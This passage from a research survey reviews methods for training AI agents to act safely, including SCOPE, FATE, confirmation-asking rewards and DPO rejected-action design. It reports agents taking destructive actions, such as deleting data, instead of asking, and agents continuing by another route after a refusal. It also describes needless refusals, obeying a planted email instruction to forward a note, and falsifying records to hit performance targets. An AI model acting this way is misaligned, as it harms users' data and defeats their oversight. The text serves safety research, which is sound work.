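where $r_c$ runs from 0 to 1 for completing the task, and $r_s$ is 1 if the agent never triggers the hazard and 0 otherwise. Refusing one of these tasks earns nothing, and neither does completing it unsafely.

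These differ from preference pairs because they are pairs of *tasks*, and the trainer wants a good attempt at each. They include cases that *SafeBranch*'s training data lacked, in which no precaution is necessary and the agent should go ahead.

Kang and colleagues had a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Plus, attempt the tasks. They kept 2,199 successful attempts at ordinary tasks and 460 attempts at hazardous ones in which the model identified the risk and finished safely. They added 81 refusals of harmful requests or of tasks with no safe route, then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the mixture with supervised fine-tuning. They also trained versions on parts of the data, for the same number of steps, to see what each kind of trajectory contributed.

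| Training data | Ordinary tasks completed (OSWorld) | Attacks avoided (OS-BLIND) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and safe completions | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and a larger number of refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Refusals account for most of the attack avoidance. They make up 3% of the full dataset, but adding them to the other two kinds of example raised avoidance from 13.0% to 66.3%. One possible reason is that refusals use similar words whatever the task, so a few examples can reinforce one another. Each safe completion, by contrast, depends on what is on the screen.

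Safe completions seem to help the agent stay useful, though the evidence is weaker. When Kang and colleagues replaced them with more refusals, the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 6.5 percentage points, or about 23 of OSWorld's 361 tasks. Leaving them out without adding refusals lowered the rate by only 1.2 points, or four or five tasks. The larger drop may reflect the harm from extra refusals more than the loss of safe completions. The training settings also list only one random seed.

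OS-BLIND also gives refusals an advantage. Its 300 tasks combine ordinary instructions with risky circumstances, and its score records only whether the harm happened, so an agent that did nothing would avoid every attack. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't separate safe completion from refusal or accidental failure. Their own hazardous tasks have a checker for each half of the reward, so a held-out set of them would be a fairer test of safe completion.

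They next ran reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks only. Success on OSWorld rose to 54.2%, and attack avoidance slipped from 66.3% to 64.3%. Plaut also found that safety survived later training, but that training had not made the agents more helpful. Here the agents clearly improved, which makes it more convincing that safety persists. However, the second stage was fairly light, with at most 100 rounds of four tasks each.

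None of the SCOPE versions learned from a rejected action, so the results are evidence about which demonstrations to include in SFT. DPO might respond differently to the same mixture.

### Repairing an agent's own failures

SCOPE's examples came from a stronger model. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) describes FATE, in which the agent writes its own corrections.

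The agent first attempts a set of development tasks, some of which contain planted instructions or harmful requests. Automatic checks score each attempt from 0 to 1 on security, usefulness, avoidance of needless refusal, and validity of tool calls. When an attempt fails, the agent receives the task, its own attempt and the scores, and proposes eight corrected trajectories. If the task runs in an environment, the system resets it, executes each proposal and scores it again.

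Most of the selection happens in two steps. The first removes any repair that scores below a minimum for usefulness, avoiding needless refusal, or validity. On a legitimate task under attack, these minimums are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, so a repair that merely refuses doesn't pass. For harmful requests, the usefulness minimum drops to 0.2 so a proper refusal can pass. The second step removes any repair that scores no higher than another on any of the four scores and lower on at least one. A weighted score then determines the choice among the remaining repairs.

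In one example, a user asks the agent to find a flight's arrival time in an email and add it to a travel note. The email's footer contains an instruction to forward the note to an outside address, and the agent prepares to send it. The preferred action is to ignore the footer and update the note without sending anything. In another example, the agent is too cautious and refuses to summarize some calendar invitations because one reminder mentions account security. The preferred action is to read the invitations and summarize them.

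FATE's rules set no minimum for security, which is odd for a safety method. An unsafe repair could pass the second step if it were more useful than every safe one, and only the weighted score would then penalize it. A trainer using this method on irreversible actions would want to add a security minimum.

Yin and colleagues fine-tune the agent on the chosen repairs, then train it with reinforcement learning similar to GRPO, using the same weighted score to reward new repairs. After two rounds, they test the agent on held-out tasks from AgentDojo and AgentHarm. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B.

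| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Harmful requests obeyed | Harmful requests properly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.812 | 0.132 | 0.719 | 0.156 |
| SFT on the failed attempts | 0.834 | 0.108 | 0.750 | 0.125 |
| Repairs without a second check | 0.621 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.625 |
| Repairs chosen for security alone | 0.552 | 0.286 | 0.141 | 0.703 |
| No score for needless refusal | 0.558 | 0.302 | 0.156 | 0.734 |
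| Repairs by a stronger model | 0.568 | 0.344 | 0.172 | 0.734 |
| SFT on the chosen repairs only | 0.572 | 0.361 | 0.172 | 0.750 |
| Full method | 0.540 | 0.392 | 0.125 | 0.812 |

The full method also raised success on benign tasks from 0.742 to 0.836 and lowered needless refusals from 0.104 to 0.082. Four other models of 8 to 14 billion parameters improved by similar amounts on AgentDojo. Attacks on Qwen3-8B still succeeded more than half the time. Limiting which tools an untrained agent can use with a filter produced a nearly as low attack success rate (0.552), but the agent then completed only 31.2% of its tasks under attack.

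When repairs were chosen for security alone and didn't have to be useful, the agent completed 28.6% of its tasks under attack, versus 39.2% with the full method. Attacks succeeded about as rarely in both cases, so a trainer who looked only at the attack rate would have missed most of the difference.

SFT on the chosen repairs, with no reinforcement learning afterward, produced about 90% of the improvement on all four measures, so most of the benefit came from selecting good corrections. The remaining gap may also be small in absolute terms. Almost all of the AgentHarm scores are multiples of 1/64, which suggests a test set of about 64 tasks. If so, the gap in obeyed harmful requests is only three tasks. The scores for repairs without a second check are another reason for caution, because they are identical on all four measures to those for a run with a quarter of the usual checks.

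FATE also leaves the failed attempt and the feedback in the prompt during training. In *SafeBranch*, leaving the hint in the prompt roughly halved safe success. Yin and colleagues' agents still improved on held-out tasks, but without a comparison to agents trained on the original prompts, it's hard to know whether those would have improved more.

Each failed attempt and its repair would make a natural whole-trajectory pair for DPO, but Yin and colleagues don't report training on them that way.

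### Training an agent to ask

SCOPE and FATE don't teach agents to ask the user questions. SCOPE's agent has no action for this, and FATE's instructions for writing repairs mention only completing the task or refusing it. *AgentAlign* (2025) defines safety training as learning to choose between executing and refusing a task. Under that definition, an agent that doesn't know whether the backups matter can only guess or refuse.

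A third option appears in the work of Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*. They sort requests into benign, malicious and sensitive ones, and train the agent to execute the first, refuse the second and verify the third with the user. A sensitive request is one that may be innocent but calls for a risky action. Leaving aside checks on formatting, the reward for it is

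$$R = C\,\big[\,yA + (1-y)(1-A)\,\big],$$

where $C$ is 1 if the agent asks for approval, $y$ is 1 if the user says yes, and $A$ is 1 if the agent then acts. The agent earns 1 only if it asks and then does as the user says. On benign requests it earns nothing if it asks, which discourages needless questions.

After training on all three kinds of request and on malicious tool results, a 7-billion-parameter model handled 97.3% of sensitive requests correctly on Sha and colleagues' own test, up from zero. It refused or otherwise resisted 99.9% of malicious requests, up from 0.9%. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 86.2% on sensitive requests and 99.2% on malicious ones.

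The evidence that the agents stayed useful is mixed, although Sha and colleagues conclude that they did. On the researchers' own test of ordinary tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 56.0 to 92.5. On BFCL-Live, a public test of tool calls, it fell from 75.2 to 54.7, and the larger model fell from 74.8 to 42.2. Some of that loss could come from the agents asking questions too often when the test expects a tool call, but the researchers don't break down the errors.

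Their simulated user answers yes or no at random. This teaches the agent to obey the answer, but because the answer doesn't depend on whether the action is dangerous or the question is clear, the agent can't learn which questions bring out useful information. It learns when to ask from the category label alone, which depends on the type of action. In one of their examples, an administrator tells the agent to remove the temporary files in a particular cache folder. The agent stops to request approval, although the administrator has authority over the folder and has just named it. The request contains only the name of the deletion tool, so the administrator learns nothing new from it.

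The reward is also all or nothing. *RUBAS* (2026) criticizes this kind of reward for failing to capture the trade-off between safety and helpfulness, and instead scores tool use, arguments, the reply and task completion separately.

OpenAI has trained its coding models for related behavior. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made. During reinforcement learning, it therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. OpenAI handled asking separately, by adding instructions to the coding tool's prompt that tell the model to clarify such conflicts with the user before proceeding.

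That training did not solve the problem for later models. According to The Decoder, the system card for GPT-5.6 describes the model looking for alternatives and taking destructive actions instead of asking. OpenAI later found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. In an account of its long-running agents, OpenAI says it trained against unwanted actions taken without permission. Asking about the backups at step 14 helps little if the agent has forgotten the answer by step 60. In the same account, OpenAI reports that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer.

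### What asking costs

Asking is attractive because it lets the person who knows the answer make the decision. Suppose an agent is about to act, the user would object with probability $p$, and the action would then do harm $L$. If the agent asks, an objecting user notices the problem with probability $q$, and the interruption costs $c$. Asking is better than acting when

$$p\,q\,L > c.$$

A two-minute question is clearly worthwhile if there is a 30% chance that the backups matter and losing them would mean 20 hours of extra work. It isn't worth asking about a one-in-a-thousand chance that clearing a cache will delay the user by ten minutes.

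$q$ usually equals 1 with simulated users, but not with real ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used a coding agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

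With $q = 0.136$, asking about the backups is still worth two minutes, but it prevents far less harm. The backups matter in 30 of 100 such tasks. An attentive user would save all 30, while users like these testers would save about four. If a safe completion frees enough space, it avoids the loss without relying on the user's attention.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But evidence from real use also suggests that user review is unreliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for instance because it showed a command without its effect on the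 files. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) warns that frequent prompts lead users to ignore warnings or grant too much access.

A trainer shouldn't treat a user's approval as proof that an action was safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. If a preference dataset marked every approved command as the better action, the agent would learn to repeat unsafe commands that users had approved for those reasons.

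The form of the agent's question to the user probably matters. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown but only 3% of individual permission requests. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, so these rates don't measure vigilance directly. Still, a preferred action that reads "The only copy of last year's backups is in this folder; delete it?" gives the user more information for the decision than the name of a command does.

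Needless questions can also lead agents to skip necessary ones later. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep notes between sessions. The agents did small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note about the session. In new sessions, agents received these notes along with high-stakes tasks that called for a question or a safety check. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With notes, the rates were 66% to 81% for Sonnet and 35% to 58% for Opus, depending on the type of task.

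The user's request was reasonable in each case but concerned a chore. Reviewers rated 93% of the notes broader than what the user had said. An agent that asks only when something important is unclear would give users fewer reasons to say "stop asking". A trainer could also build branch pairs in which the user said this about a minor chore earlier in the history, and the preferred action is still to ask when the backups come up later.

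OpenAI treats asking for confirmation too often as a fault in itself. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it tracked "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" as one of the unwanted behaviors seen in an earlier model, and grouped it with deceptive behaviors.

Finally, the agent should wait for an answer after it asks a question. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) argues that confirmation helps only when the decision comes from outside the model, so a "confirmed" flag that the model sets itself offers no protection. In a training pair, the preferred action should therefore end the agent's turn. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another route, and was unsure whether it still respected the limit. A continuation pair, which covers what the agent does after the answer, could mark accepting a "no" as preferred over looking for a way around it.

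Existing training environments don't prepare agents for much of how real users respond to questions. The simulated user in Sha and colleagues' environment always replies. In ToolEmu, where Plaut's safety training made agents more likely to ask questions, asking one ends the run. A more realistic simulated user would know which files matter and answer accordingly, but would sometimes approve without reading or not reply at all. The reward could then include a small penalty for each question.

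### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares refusal, asking and safe completion as preferred actions in DPO. SCOPE compares two of them under SFT, but its score doesn't distinguish between them. FATE uses both SFT and reinforcement learning to train agents to complete or refuse tasks. Sha and colleagues use reinforcement learning alone, as does MOSAIC, whose agents can end a run by refusing. The results can't be ranked because the models, tasks and measures all differ.

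A direct test would use the same histories, with the same rejected action for each, in four datasets. The histories would have to include harmful goals, missing permission, hazards with a safe way around them, and no hazard at all. Three of the datasets would differ only in the preferred action, and the fourth would use whichever action is right for each history. The agent itself should write all the preferred actions, because the Meta-SecAlign results suggest that their source can matter as much as their content. Refusals are usually short and similar, so the trainer would also need to check whether length and repeated wording explain any advantage from training on them.

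## What the rejected action should be

Training discourages whatever action the trainer pairs with the safe one. A *blatant failure* is an action that someone writes or elicits because it is plainly wrong, such as wiping the whole disk to free space. A *near miss* differs from the safe action in a small detail that makes it unsafe. If the user allows the agent to delete last year's backups but not this year's, deleting the folder `backups/2025` is safe and deleting the whole `backups` folder is a near miss. An *on-policy error* is a mistake the agent itself made when the trainer let it act.

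These categories overlap, because an error can be close to the safe action however it was produced. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small models in a simulated office. Under one of their rules, a program replaces a correct agent's request for confirmation with the destructive call, so the error differs from the safe behavior only in skipping the question. Before this training, the Qwen3-4B model also made errors of this kind on its own, 94 times in 498 tasks.

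Other researchers aim for one category. In *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro produced rejected examples by damaging good ones, for instance by leaving out an essential tool call or inventing its contents. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025), which deals with single replies, looks for on-policy errors that are also near misses, meaning wrong solutions that are close to a good one and that the model is confident in.

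### When a pair stops teaching

The DPO weight, $\sigma(-\beta m)$, falls to a value $w$ when

$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{1-w}{w}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair has lost 90% of its original weight at a margin of 29.4 and 99% at a margin of 52.9. With $\beta = 0.05$, both margins double. For a blatant failure 30 tokens long, training can reach a margin of 29.4 by lowering each token's log-probability by about 1. A near miss may differ from the safe action in only two or three tokens, which have to supply most of the margin, so the pair will tend to influence training for longer.

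The margin starts at zero for every pair, however unlikely the agent was to take the rejected action before training. A pair therefore begins with full weight even if it lowers the probability of an action the agent would take only once in a million attempts.

The earlier numerical example makes the difference visible. Asking, which starts at 0.100, is the preferred action, and the trainer makes the same two updates with different rejected actions:

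| Rejected action | Its initial probability | Asks | Deletes the backups | Clears a cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups | 0.600 | 0.335 | 0.286 | 0.253 |
| Wipe the disk | 0.000001 | 0.228 | 0.515 | 0.172 |
| Clear a cache | 0.200 | 0.255 | 0.577 | 0.073 |

The margin is 1.95 and the loss is 0.600 in all three cases, so the trainer couldn't tell them apart from the training curve. When wiping the disk is the rejected action, deletion becomes less likely only because asking becomes more likely. Real actions share parameters, so discouraging a disk wipe might also discourage other deletions, including ones the user wants.

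Rejected actions can become irrelevant even if they were realistic at first. Kovalenko and Redchych ran SFT on correct trajectories before preference training, and this alone eliminated unconfirmed destructive calls on the kinds of task used in training. The agent had probably already stopped making many of the errors in their 7,580 pairs, which may partly explain why DPO added nothing to further SFT. The agent still skipped confirmations with unfamiliar shopping tools, but the confirmation pairs covered only office tools.

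The gradient can also vanish when the safe and rejected actions are nearly identical, because their gradients mostly cancel. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) reports that the gradient approached zero on pairs in which a model had deliberately inserted an error into a correct tool call. This cancellation could be the cause, but so could large margins. Training on very similar pairs can also make the safe action less likely.

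### What the rejected examples must contain

For single replies, the quality of the rejected reply matters little compared with that of the preferred one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) sorted chat replies into five levels of quality and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations. When the best reply was always preferred, the model scored between 33.6% and 36.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, whichever level was rejected. Raising the preferred reply from the second-lowest level to the best, with the worst reply always rejected, improved the score from 25.8% to 36.5%.

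Pan and colleagues also derived the policy that minimizes the DPO loss:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_w(y \mid x)}{p_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the frequencies of output $y$ among the preferred and rejected outputs. With $\beta = 0.1$, an output that is half as common among the preferred outputs as among the rejected ones gets multiplied by about 0.001. Two sets of rejected replies have similar effects if they differ only in replies that are rare among the preferred ones, which helps explain why the quality of the rejected reply made so little difference.

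The formula doesn't cover outputs that appear in neither set. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that such an output gets no direct update, although its probability can move along with those of similar outputs. This work also concerns single replies, but it suggests that an agent's rejected attempts may do little to discourage an unsafe action they don't contain.

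Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, tested this with Qwen3-8B on AgentDojo's banking, travel and office tasks, some of which contained planted instructions. A program checked every tool call against a written policy. Under one rule, for example, the agent may send money only to a recipient whom the user has named or who already appears in the account records. Yu first fine-tuned the agent on its own successful attempts that followed the policy, then ran DPO with such attempts as the preferred half. Only the rejected half varied:

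| Rejected attempts | Share that broke the policy | Test runs that broke the policy | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Failures that followed the policy | 0% | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Successful attacks | 54% | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Any failures | 55% | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Policy violations | 100% | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

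The trained agent broke the policy less often when more of the rejected attempts had broken it. Using the agent's own failures as the rejected attempts didn't help if they contained no violation. The smaller size of that dataset (73 pairs against 113) doesn't explain the gap, because training on 73 of the pairs with violations still reduced violating runs to 6.2%. Rejecting successful attacks prevented attacks as well as rejecting violations did, but it left more than twice as many violations.

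Yu's pairs compare attempts with different histories, so they aren't branch pairs, but Yu did cut off each violating attempt right after the forbidden call. Cutting at a random step instead raised the share of violating runs from 9.2% to 16.9%, although each figure comes from one training run and the effect could be close to zero. The same program labeled the training data and scored the tests, so these results measure compliance with the particular policy that program checks.

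Some of the improvement came from the agent avoiding tools altogether. In the banking data, payments appeared among the rejected attempts but not among the safe ones. After training, the agent made 2.2 permitted payments per 100 test runs, down from 24.4. On travel tasks that required a calendar entry, its completion rate fell from 64.3% to zero, even though the data contained 25 legitimate calendar entries. In a separate experiment on airline bookings, the agent stopped changing any records.

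Yu concludes that a restricted action has to appear in both permitted and forbidden contexts, and that even this may not be enough. This is a good argument for making the rejected action a near miss. If every deletion in the data is on the rejected side, the agent can lower its loss by never deleting anything. That doesn't work for a pair that prefers deleting last year's backups to deleting all of them, because both actions are deletions.

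### Sampling the agent's own mistakes

In Chen and Yuille's Agentic-DPO, the rejected action is the one the agent is most likely to take instead of the expert's. The method starts with SFT on the expert trajectories and uses the resulting model as the reference model. After training on a batch of pairs, it draws new mistakes from the updated agent, for five rounds in total.

These new rounds matter because they replace old mistakes, which otherwise keep nearly all their DPO weight. Chen and Yuille set $\beta$ to 0.008 and divide it by the square root of the longer action's length in tokens. When the longer action has 100 tokens, a margin of 30 therefore lowers the weight only from 0.5 to 0.494.

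Chen and Yuille tested the method on StableToolBench, the retail tasks of τ-bench, and Mind2Web, in which the agent chooses the next operation on a recorded web page. It had the highest average in every comparison with ETO, GRPO and three forms of SFT. On Mind2Web, the 9-billion-parameter model chose the right step 64.4% of the time when trained with the method and 56.8% when trained with ETO. The method's small lead over GRPO on τ-bench at that size was within the variation between runs.

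Chen and Yuille also removed parts of the method one at a time. The 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on StableToolBench fell from 90.9% to zero without the initial SFT, because the model stopped producing valid tool calls. Accuracy fell to 72.5% without the SFT loss during preference training. They didn't replace the agent's mistakes with written errors or another model's in any of these ablations, so the results can't show how much the source of the rejected action matters.

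Chen and Yuille tested how many actions to sample at each step. Sampling two to four worked better than sampling one, and sampling more than four added little. They conclude that one plausible mistake per step is enough, but extra samples also produce more pairs. If the agent agrees with the expert 80% of the time, one sample yields a pair at 20% of steps, while four samples yield at least one at 59%. The value of fresh mistakes also varied with model size. The 9-billion-parameter model reached its best result after one round, while the smallest model needed several and then began to overfit.

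In CSO, Li and colleagues made a more direct comparison by keeping the same steps and changing which model supplied each action. When the preferred action was a successful one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rejecting the agent's own failed action led to 49.5% accuracy on GAIA, against 46.6% for rejecting a failed action from Claude, a difference of about three of 103 questions. Switching the preferred action to one of the agent's own successes lowered accuracy to 42.7%. The agent's own errors therefore seem somewhat more useful to reject than another model's, but the quality of the preferred action again mattered more.

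### When the agent makes too few mistakes

An agent that rarely errs provides few errors to train on. Uyar, an independent researcher, ran into this problem in a small study, *First-Unsafe-Step Counterfactual DPO for KPI-Gaming in Autonomous LLM Agents*. The study used ODCV-Bench, which gives an agent a performance target that is easier to reach by breaking a rule, for example by falsifying a record. Uyar ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 384 times on 24 training scenarios. A program rated the severity of the agent's actions and located the first one that reached level 3.

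For each unsafe action in the 36 unsafe runs, Uyar used templates to write up to three corrections: a small safe step, a different plan, or a report that the target was out of reach. This produced 72 accepted pairs, but they covered only 36 unsafe moments from nine scenarios. Training on the pairs with either SFT or DPO did not make the agent safer.

Uyar calls this a "capability-safety bottleneck". Breaking a rule to reach a target can take several competent steps, so a weak agent may fail before it can do harm. The explanation is plausible, since the untrained model met its target in only 12.5% of test runs. But Uyar tested only one model, so the study can't distinguish a lack of ability from a tendency to follow the rules. The shortage also depends on the tasks, since *SafeBranch* found about 15 times as many violations per attempt.

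More attempts would yield more errors, but each error would take more attempts to find as the agent improves. At Uyar's rate, collecting 1,000 unsafe runs would take about 10,700 attempts. If the agent did harm once in 10,000 attempts, collecting that many would take ten million. Making the agent's choices more random would produce errors faster, but the agent wouldn't make some of those errors at its normal setting.

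Harder situations also produce more errors. Yu's planted instructions helped yield 113 pairs from 2,351 attempts. But the histories in these pairs contain attacks, and an agent that learns to resist planted instructions hasn't necessarily learned to be careful when nobody is attacking it. Yu's training and test tasks also used the same attacker goals, so the results don't show how the agent would respond to new ones.

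Errors borrowed from a weaker model are plentiful, but they may be ones the agent no longer makes. The weaker model's wording may also differ from the agent's, so DPO can increase the margin by discouraging that style instead of the unsafe decision. Written errors have the same drawbacks, although a rule can place them at the right step. A trainer could also prompt the agent to be careless and then delete that prompt from the training data. The error would be in the agent's own words, but the agent might almost never make it without the prompt.

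Written errors are worth considering for rare and severe harms, because the agent may take too long to make an error like wiping a user's disk on its own in testing. Before using a written error, the trainer can check how probable it is under the current agent. If the probability is tiny, the agent would probably learn more from pairs with a different history that makes the error more likely than from extra pairs with the original history.

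### When the rejected action was also safe

Counting every departure from the expert as an error can also produce *false negatives*, which are acceptable actions labeled as bad. In the numerical example, clearing a cache was a false negative. The first update on that pair slightly raised the probability that the agent would delete the backups, to 60.8%.

Agentic-DPO's filter removes only actions that match the expert's tool and arguments, so a different search query that finds the same information would still count as a rejected action. Choosing the agent's most probable alternative may cause more acceptable actions to be rejected as the agent improves, because that alternative will often be fine when the agent is good. A pair could even train the agent to act less safely, for example if the expert deleted the backups and the agent would have asked first.

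*PivotRL* (2026), from NVIDIA and the University of California, Berkeley, measures how much exact matching limits reinforcement learning. The researchers placed an agent at random steps of expert trajectories and rewarded it only if its action matched the expert's exactly. On τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, the agent scored 57.3%, slightly below the 58.4% from SFT on the same data. At 71% of the steps sampled on τ²-Bench and a coding benchmark, all the agent's actions received the same reward, so the agent had nothing to learn from those steps.

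The researchers then kept only steps where the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and rewarded any action that a checker judged acceptable. Depending on the task, the checker was a comparison of normalized text, a task-specific rule or a language model. The score on τ²-Bench rose to 63.8%, and in an ablation the full gain required both changes. In theory, this kind of reward also preserves the agent's relative preferences among acceptable actions. For example, an agent that clears caches twice as often as it asks would keep that ratio as both actions became more likely.

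DPO needs a similar check on the rejected action. The trainer can require that the action break a rule or cause harm, as Yu did with the policy program. But such programs make mistakes. In 26 of the 71 successful training attempts that the program flagged, Yu found that the forbidden call was exactly what the user had requested. None of these mistakes entered the DPO pairs, but only because the agent had no compliant success on those tasks to pair them with. Yu recommends running the untrained agent's attempts through the checker before training and looking for requested actions that the checker refuses.

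Checking outcomes also improves the data. CSO scored 49.5% with 671 pairs whose preferred action had led to success, and 43.6% with 4,126 unverified pairs. That check can still leave a harmless action on the rejected side, so for safety the trainer should examine both actions. If asking and clearing a cache are both safe, the trainer can prefer each of them to deleting the backups and leave out the pair that compares the two.

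## When training also lowers the probability of the safe action

DPO can leave the safe action in a pair less probable than it was before training, even when the trainer has checked both actions. In this side effect, called *likelihood displacement*, probability moves from the preferred output to outputs outside the pair.

Suppose the agent has three options at step 14. It can ask about the backups, delete them, or overwrite them with empty files, which frees the same space and destroys the same data. In the training pair, asking is the preferred action and deleting is the rejected one. Overwriting never appears in the training data. The model computes the scores for all three actions from the same parameters, so changing one score also changes the others. Suppose that whenever training lowers the score for deleting by 3, it also lowers the score for asking by 1 and raises the score for overwriting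 by 1.

| | Ask | Delete | Overwrite | Either unsafe action | Margin | Loss, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Early | 0.380 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.620 | 0.90 | 0.649 |
| Later | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 1.79 | 0.608 |
| End | 0.155 | 0.019 | 0.826 | 0.845 | 2.77 | 0.564 |

By the end of training, the agent asks about half as often as before and destroys the backups 85% of the time, up from 70%. Yet the margin and the loss improve in every row, and a test that counted only deletions would show a drop from 60% to 2%.

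### Why the preferred action can lose

The simplified model from earlier sections, with one independent score per action, can't produce this result, because a DPO step there always makes the preferred action more probable. Displacement requires shared parameters. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two outputs' log-probabilities, and $\eta$ for the learning rate. One small DPO step on a single pair then changes the preferred output's log-probability by about

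$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big).$$

The preferred output loses probability if the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected output's gradient to be longer. An output's gradient tends to grow as the output becomes less probable, so the risk of lowering the preferred output's probability can increase as training makes the rejected action less likely. In the example, the probability of asking rises at first and falls later.

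Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) traced the overlap to the model's internal vectors in *Unintentional Unalignment*, an earlier study of single replies with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. A language model turns the text so far into a hidden vector, then scores each possible next token by the dot product of that vector with the token's output vector, $W$. If the preferred output $w$ and the rejected output $l$ are single tokens, training moves the hidden vector in the direction $W_w - W_l$. A third token $z$ gains most if $W_z$ points the same way.

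The three actions could have the output vectors $(1, 0)$ for asking, $(2, -1)$ for deleting and $(0, 1)$ for overwriting. Subtracting the vector for deleting from the one for asking gives $(-1, 1)$. The dot products of this difference with the three vectors are $-1$, $-3$ and $1$, which match the score changes in the example if the output vectors stay fixed. The subtraction cancels whatever two similar outputs have in common, so the remaining direction may have little to do with what made the preferred output good.

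To show this, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", its probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They call such a shift catastrophic, and call it benign when the probability goes to an equally good output. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" gained. The shift would also be benign if it led an agent to ask about the backups in different words.

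### A model trained to refuse that refused less

For longer replies, Razin and colleagues derived the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over all token positions in the preferred and rejected replies. A higher score predicts more displacement. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat replies, and trained on groups of 512 from five points in the ranking. The groups with higher scores lost more probability on their preferred replies, in exactly the predicted order. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the losses.

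They then trained two models to refuse harmful requests. Each model wrote two replies to every request, and they always labeled a refusal as better than a reply that complied. The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of the requests both replies were refusals, and they used a general reward model to choose between them. Although refusal was the only goal of the training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

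Pairs in which both replies refused, or both complied, tended to have the highest CHES scores after an adjustment for length. Training on either kind alone also lowered refusal rates. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest adjusted scores, refusal rates rose instead. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but when they kept more, the rates fell again. This is another reason to leave out pairs that compare two safe actions, such as asking and clearing a cache. But at the 5% setting, the filter would leave only 24 of the 475 training pairs in *SafeBranch*.

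### What later studies add

Several groups reported the basic effect before Razin and colleagues, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that describe it, including theirs. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) contains a theorem that a preferred reply can lose probability when the two replies are similar, and a training curve that rises slowly and then declines.

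*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss can keep falling just by making the rejected reply less likely, whatever happens to the preferred one. In the three-action example, raising the probability of asking from 0.3 to 1 would add only 1.2 to the margin, while lowering the probability of deletion can add any amount.

Some declines are not displacement in the strict sense. In the vision-language training described in *ACPO* (2026), the preferred replies' implicit reward under DPO rose and then fell to about +2, while the rejected replies' reward reached −25. A positive reward means that the preferred replies were still more probable than before training, so the model had lost only part of an earlier gain.

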